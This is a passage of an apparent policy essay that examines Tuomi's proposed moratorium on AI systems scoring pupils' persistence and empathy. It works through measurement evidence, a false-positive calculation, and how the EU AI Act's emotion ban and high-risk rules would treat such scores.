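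Logs of what pupils do are a more direct way to measure these skills. In *The validity of a game-based assessment of persistence*, Ventura and Shute (2013) had 154 students play a difficult physics game for about four hours. They calculated persistence from the time students spent on problems, including the ones they never solved. The measure predicted how much physics the students learned, even after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge, gaming experience and enjoyment of the game. This is fairly strong evidence for both Tuomi and his critics, since it means that ordinary educational software can collect a usable measure of persistence while pupils are working on something else.

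Language models can estimate personality traits from writing. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate users' Big Five scores from their Facebook posts, without training the models for the task. The estimates correlated with users' own questionnaire answers at 0.29 on average, which accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people (0.29² ≈ 0.08). Much stronger models have appeared since, so 0.29 is a poor guide to what is possible now. Facebook posts also differ from school essays. Comparing any model's estimates with self-reports can show only how well the model predicts what people say about themselves, and those answers have the faults already described.

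These studies suggest that the skills can be measured, but how well depends on the evidence used. A pupil's face is weak evidence, while several hours of their behaviour on hard problems can be quite good evidence. Tuomi is partly right both that people can be sorted very early and that the components are hard to measure in schools. Better software will probably make the difficulty of measurement a weaker argument for the moratorium.

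### What schools already record

Schools can start a file on a pupil without any of these advanced methods. Panorama Education, an American company, supplies questionnaires about qualities such as grit and self-management. Pupils answer, for instance, how likely they are to try again after failing at an important goal. Staff can view the results alongside attendance, behaviour and grades. In RedCritter Teacher, which works more like a game, teachers award points and badges, and pupils can exchange the points for rewards. Badges for perseverance, which look harmless individually, amount after a few years to a record of which children their teachers considered perseverant.

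Both products can collect such data without machine learning, so the moratorium would not stop the collection. It would stop only the later step of training a model on the results or feeding them into one. That step has become easier as schools have accumulated digital records. But the existence of the products doesn't show that schools use them to sort pupils. A school may use low scores to decide which pupils get extra support, or may never look at the scores.

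### What better accuracy would and wouldn't fix

Suppose a school system runs a detector for lack of persistence on 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom really lack persistence. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the pupils who lack persistence, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it clears 80% of those who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack persistence | 80 | 20 | 100 |
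| Do not lack it | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flags (31%) are right, so a teacher who believes a flag will usually be wrong, even though the developer can honestly advertise 80% accuracy. Persistent pupils outnumber the others nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false flags. Raising the specificity to 95% would cut the false flags from 180 to 45 and make 64% of all flags right.

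Even if the detector were perfect and correctly flagged exactly 100 pupils, a selective school could still turn all 100 away. They might be worse off than under the bad detector, because a pupil can at least dispute a doubtful score. The perfect detector would pass an accuracy audit, so accuracy requirements alone can't resolve Tuomi's concern about sorting.

A flag that was correct when a pupil received it can go out of date. With the rounded correlation of 0.5 used above, about 32 of the 100 would still be in the lowest tenth seven years later. That figure is somewhat too low for a perfect detector, because noise in ordinary tests makes people seem to change more than they do. If those tests have a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between true levels is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, and about 41 of the 100 would remain. The other 59 would have a label that is no longer correct. A school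 could reduce the harm from these outdated labels by deleting old scores.

### Tuomi's standard of evidence

Tuomi has since questioned the evidence in his own field, AI in education. 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) quotes his 2025 paper *What counts as evidence in AI & ED*, which finds some positive effects but concludes that existing evidence "should not be used to guide policy or practice". He mainly criticised meta-analyses that pool studies of very different kinds and quality. One, by Wang and Fan, combined 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported large benefits for learning. Tuomi pointed out that some of these studies came from low-quality and possibly predatory journals, and the publisher later retracted the meta-analysis.

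Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes how Lawson and colleagues checked two meta-analyses on ChatGPT and found that most of the underlying studies had not properly compared like with like.

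Tuomi's criticism of the ChatGPT research would also weaken the best evidence against his doubts about teaching. In the 2011 meta-analysis of school programmes, 91% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so someone who accepts that criticism can't quote the average of 0.57 as proof that schools can teach empathy. *Disentangling the Effects of Social and Emotional Learning Programs* (Ha, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) is a newer meta-analysis that looks at academic achievement. In Education Next's *Do Universal SEL Programs Raise Test Scores?*, Anna Egalite objects that its 40 studies cover yoga and Tai Chi as well as ordinary classroom programmes, and that it counts one trial three times.

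But a moratorium is also a policy, and there is even less evidence for it. None of the studies discussed here measures what happened to pupils after a school system adopted such software.

Tuomi could reply that justifying a halt takes less evidence than justifying a rollout. If nobody knows whether a product works and it could harm children for years, waiting is the cautious choice. That is a reasonable position, but his 2025 verdict covers AI in education generally, so the same reasoning would also halt an AI algebra tutor. To single out data on persistence and empathy, he needs evidence that these data carry a special risk, and the stability research provides less of it than he seems to assume.

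The prediction that schools would sort pupils by these data is the easiest part of the case to test, and researchers could do it without building a detector. In districts that already hold years of survey scores and badges, they could check whether pupils with low scores ended up in different classes from equally able pupils with high scores.

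## 2023 to 2026: EU law and Tuomi's alternative

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is much stricter on emotion recognition in schools than the 2021 draft, which would often have required a school only to tell pupils about the system. Article 5(1)(f) bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

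### What the emotion ban covers

The ban does not mention biometric data. This matters because software can guess that a pupil is frustrated from an essay or a log of clicks as well as from a face. Elsewhere, the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, but the ban doesn't use that term. In *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the European Commission interpreted the ban consistently with that definition and concluded that it covers only inferences from biometric data. Software that infers emotions from the content of someone's writing therefore falls outside it.

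The Commission interprets "biometric data" broadly, including posture, voice, eye movements and typing rhythm, whether or not the data could identify anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, objects that one of the Act's recitals ties the concept to data protection law, which does require that the data can identify someone. On that reading, many emotion detectors would fall outside the ban. The Commission's guidelines can't settle the matter. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

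The European Commission also interprets "emotion" broadly. In its view, a school may not use such a system to infer pupils' interest or attention, or to assess their motivation, and a company can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Merely observing that a pupil is smiling is allowed. So is tracking a student's eyes during an online exam to catch the use of forbidden notes, provided the software doesn't also look for anxiety. A language app that reads emotions is lawful if people choose to use it outside school, but not if a school requires it.

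The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified medical devices and could allow, for example, a system that helps a student with autism. A system intended to detect depression among pupils would remain illegal. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether the ban extends to inferring intentions, such as planning to drop out of school.

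In a footnote to the guidelines, the European Commission cites a 2020 study on AI in education that Tuomi wrote for the European Parliament. The footnote concerns vocational schools and is not evidence that his 2022 article influenced the ban.

### The high-risk list and its exemption

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. It now has four for education, where the 2021 draft had two:

- deciding on access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to one
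- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or will be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system off this list if the provider judges that the system's task is minor enough. The system must do a narrow procedural job, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past human decisions, or prepare for an assessment that somebody else makes. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for would qualify.

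The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or behaviour. Scoring pupils' persistence is profiling in this sense. But the rule applies only to systems already listed in Annex III, so profiling pupils for an unlisted purpose does not bring a system under Annex III.

The scope of the list depends on interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give dozens of examples. The consultation on them closed on 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

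For education, the European Commission relies mainly on the distinction between summative and formative assessment, which Tuomi also uses. Software that grades tests counting towards a final mark is high-risk. Tutoring systems, programs that adjust the difficulty of exercises, and platforms that track pupils' engagement and report it to teachers are not high-risk, as long as they only support learning. A learning assistant that gives pupils feedback becomes high-risk if teachers also use its reports to decide grades. Placement tools are high-risk even though a teacher can overrule them, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for.

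Parts of the draft are hard to reconcile. The Commission counts "automatically steering" a pupil towards remedial or more advanced material as a use of an evaluation, but leaves adaptive learning systems off the high-risk list. It would also exempt a tool that analyses a student's typing and mouse movements to confirm a supervisor's suspicion of cheating, even though the tool evaluates an individual's behaviour, which looks a lot like profiling.

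The draft also shows where EU policy differs from Tuomi's position. One of its examples of a high-risk system assigns pupils with special educational needs to programmes, and may use behavioural assessments, teachers' comments on social skills and psychologists' reports on emotional intelligence. The Commission would let companies sell such a system if they meet the requirements, but the moratorium would prevent them from using those data in it.

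### The postponement to December 2027

None of the duties for high-risk AI systems in education apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the kind listed in Annex III. The delay does not cover the ban on emotion recognition.

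Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of this law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, the authoritative record of EU laws, dates Parliament's position 16 June, the Council's decision 29 June and the regulation itself 8 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote (423 to 57, with 174 abstentions), also fits adoption in June.

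The postponement gives companies sixteen more months to sell software that places pupils according to their persistence without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, which is roughly the opposite of what a moratorium would do.

### One persistence score in three systems

Suppose a company uses machine learning to give each pupil a persistence score from 1 to 10. EU law treats the score very differently depending on where it comes from and who uses it.

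| How the score works | What the AI Act does | What the moratorium would do |
|---|---|---|
| A camera infers it from pupils' faces | Bans it, on the Commission's reading | Stop it |
| Software infers it from platform logs, and the school uses it for placement | Allows it as high-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | Stop it |
| Software infers it from platform logs and shows it only to the pupil | Probably neither bans it nor treats it as high-risk | Stop it |

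The company might argue that the ban doesn't apply to the camera version because persistence is a trait, not an emotion. That argument would probably fail if the system works by detecting boredom or frustration, which are emotions whatever the final score is called. The argument would be stronger if the camera only timed how long a pupil looked at the screen, because that is visible behaviour. Even then, the system would be high-risk if the school used the result for placement.

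The placement version uses ordinary records of what pupils do. These aren't biometric, so the ban doesn't apply, though it would if the software inferred frustration from the rhythm of a pupil's typing. Assigning pupils to courses or levels is on the high-risk list, and the system can't use the exemption because it profiles pupils. From December 2027 the company will have to meet requirements on risk, data quality and human oversight. It could meet them all and still sell a system that sends pupils with low scores to the lower track.

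The pupil-only version is probably outside the list because it gives feedback and makes no decisions. It is profiling, but profiling matters only for systems already on the list. A version that showed the score to teachers might also be outside it, since the European Commission leaves out platforms that report engagement to teachers. This gap is more worrying because a teacher who sees a 3 next to a child's name may expect less of the child without making any formal decision that the law could cover.

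Classification also depends on the purpose the provider declares, so a score that a company honestly designed for pupils' own use could stay off the list even if schools later asked to see it. The moratorium would close that gap, but it would also rule out a use that fits Tuomi's aims. In their 2023 report for the Joint Research Centre, Tuomi and colleagues call open learner models particularly relevant and expect their importance to grow. A private persistence score could be part of such a model, though it could also just discourage the pupil.

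### Does the Act already demand too much?

The EU's legislators give some support to the view that the Act is too burdensome. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, they describe the compliance burden as "heavier than expected". They also softened a duty to make sure that staff understand AI, partly because of the cost to smaller companies.

The main cause it gives is the delay in the official technical standards. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Without the standards, a small maker of placement software has to work out for itself what would satisfy the Act. This is a good reason to postpone the duties, but it doesn't show that they are excessive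 once the standards exist. The evidence also concerns companies in general, and little of it is about school software.

The ban also prevents schools from using emotion detectors to find depressed pupils early. This loss is probably small today, since the scientific basis for reading emotions from faces is weak, but it would grow if the technology improved. The moratorium would go much further and cover software that uses no biometric data and leaves every decision to the pupil.

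### Tuomi's case against regulating by harm

Tuomi has a different complaint about the Act. In *Regulating artificial intelligence in the education domain*, a 2024 brief for the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), he argues that current regulation rests on consequentialist ethics, judging a technology by its expected outcomes and trying to prevent the bad ones. He thinks this assumes knowledge that nobody has, because causal chains never end and many effects of innovation are unintended and unpredictable.

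The brief also repeats Tuomi's complaint about narrow views of what education is for. A regulator who checks only whether a product achieves a predefined result will miss much of what schools do. For example, a generation of children may grow up defining themselves by their persistence scores, even if the scores are accurate and free of bias.

Tuomi, citing his 2022 article, writes that many important concerns in education cannot be understood as "incidents", because they relate to long-term effects on society. The 2026 amendment gives this some support. In it, the EU banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That harm was immediate and had identifiable victims, and legislators can evidently move quickly in such cases. A slow change in how schools see children would give them no comparable occasion to act, because it would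 not happen on a particular day that someone could report.

Tuomi's alternative starts from the ethical framework he published in 2023. He criticised earlier frameworks for using concepts such as privacy and transparency largely because other frameworks used them, without a coherent theory behind them. He proposed agency, social fairness and justified choice instead. The 2024 brief turns these into a question for anyone adopting AI in education: does it increase the development of human agency, and does it do so fairly? "Justified choice" means having an accepted process for answering this question. A school that buys an AI system spends money and teachers' time that could have gone elsewhere, so it owes people a justification.

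Tuomi makes two practical proposals. The first is for regulators to add an "agency development impact assessment" to the fundamental rights assessment that the Act already requires of some users of AI, including public bodies. The second is a registry of problems observed in education and their solutions, so that policymakers could learn from experience. For example, if several hundred schools reported that pupils avoided hard exercises after seeing a low persistence score, the pattern would be visible even though each report looked trivial. The registry would be less useful for changes that take ten years, because no single teacher would observe them, so researchers would need to follow pupils' scores and later careers.

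The brief does not repeat the call for a moratorium. Tuomi even suggests shifting the focus from regulation that restricts technology to what would promote human development.

### If nobody can predict the effects, why stop?

The objection to harm-based regulation also applies to the moratorium. The reason given in 2022 for the moratorium, that these systems can lead to major social problems, is a claim about consequences. And if the effects of technology are as unpredictable as the brief claims, nobody may ever understand the impact well enough to lift the moratorium.

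Tuomi writes that when people can't foresee the effects, they must make responsible choices and learn from their mistakes. That works for a bad algebra program, which a school can drop the next year, but a mistake in labelling children by personality could take a decade to notice. Waiting may be the responsible choice in that case, but the argument for it still depends on a prediction that the harm would be slow and hard to reverse, so it is also a form of consequentialism, though a more careful one.

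Another answer, based on justified choice, is that perhaps nobody should use these systems until an accepted process has approved them, whatever their effects turn out to be. However, Tuomi's example of a justification is acceptable evidence that learning and development could benefit, and asking for that evidence means considering consequences again.

He could also argue that sorting children by personality is wrong in itself because it treats them as fully formed before they can choose who to become. This argument does not depend on a forecast, and it fits his concern with agency. But he should then want a permanent ban on the sorting rather than a temporary halt on the data.

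The claim about unpredictability is also too sweeping. Nobody can foresee how persistence scores would affect a society, but anyone who knows a detector's error rates and how common the trait is can calculate how many pupils it will mislabel. Harm-based rules deal well with predictable problems like this. They need to be supplemented with something that addresses slow effects, and Tuomi's main candidate is the impact assessment.

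### Measuring agency

Assessing agency requires a way to tell whether it has grown. Tuomi doesn't supply a measure, and he rejects predefined checklists because the arguments in each case need negotiation. Without a measure or a checklist, a company would be unsure what it had to show, and two regulators could reach opposite decisions about the same product.

Agency as he defines it depends on what people are free to do and on what they themselves value. A regulator could try to study this directly by choosing at random which schools show pupils their persistence scores. After two years, researchers would compare how often pupils in the two groups of schools applied for advanced courses or finished projects they had chosen themselves. But the software may change what pupils want. A girl who hoped to become an engineer might give up the idea after two years of low scores and be content with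 an easier course. A measure based on whether pupils achieve their goals would record no loss, because she is getting everything she now wants.

It would be easier to measure a pupil's options than to measure the pupil. An inspector can find out whether pupils can see a score, challenge it and have it deleted, and which courses pupils with a low score cannot take. This requires no personality profile and would fit into an ordinary questionnaire. It covers only part of what Tuomi means by agency, since a child can have many options and still lack the confidence to use them. The Act's existing assessment also applies to high-risk systems, so if regulators only added questions to it, it would still not cover the pupil-only score.
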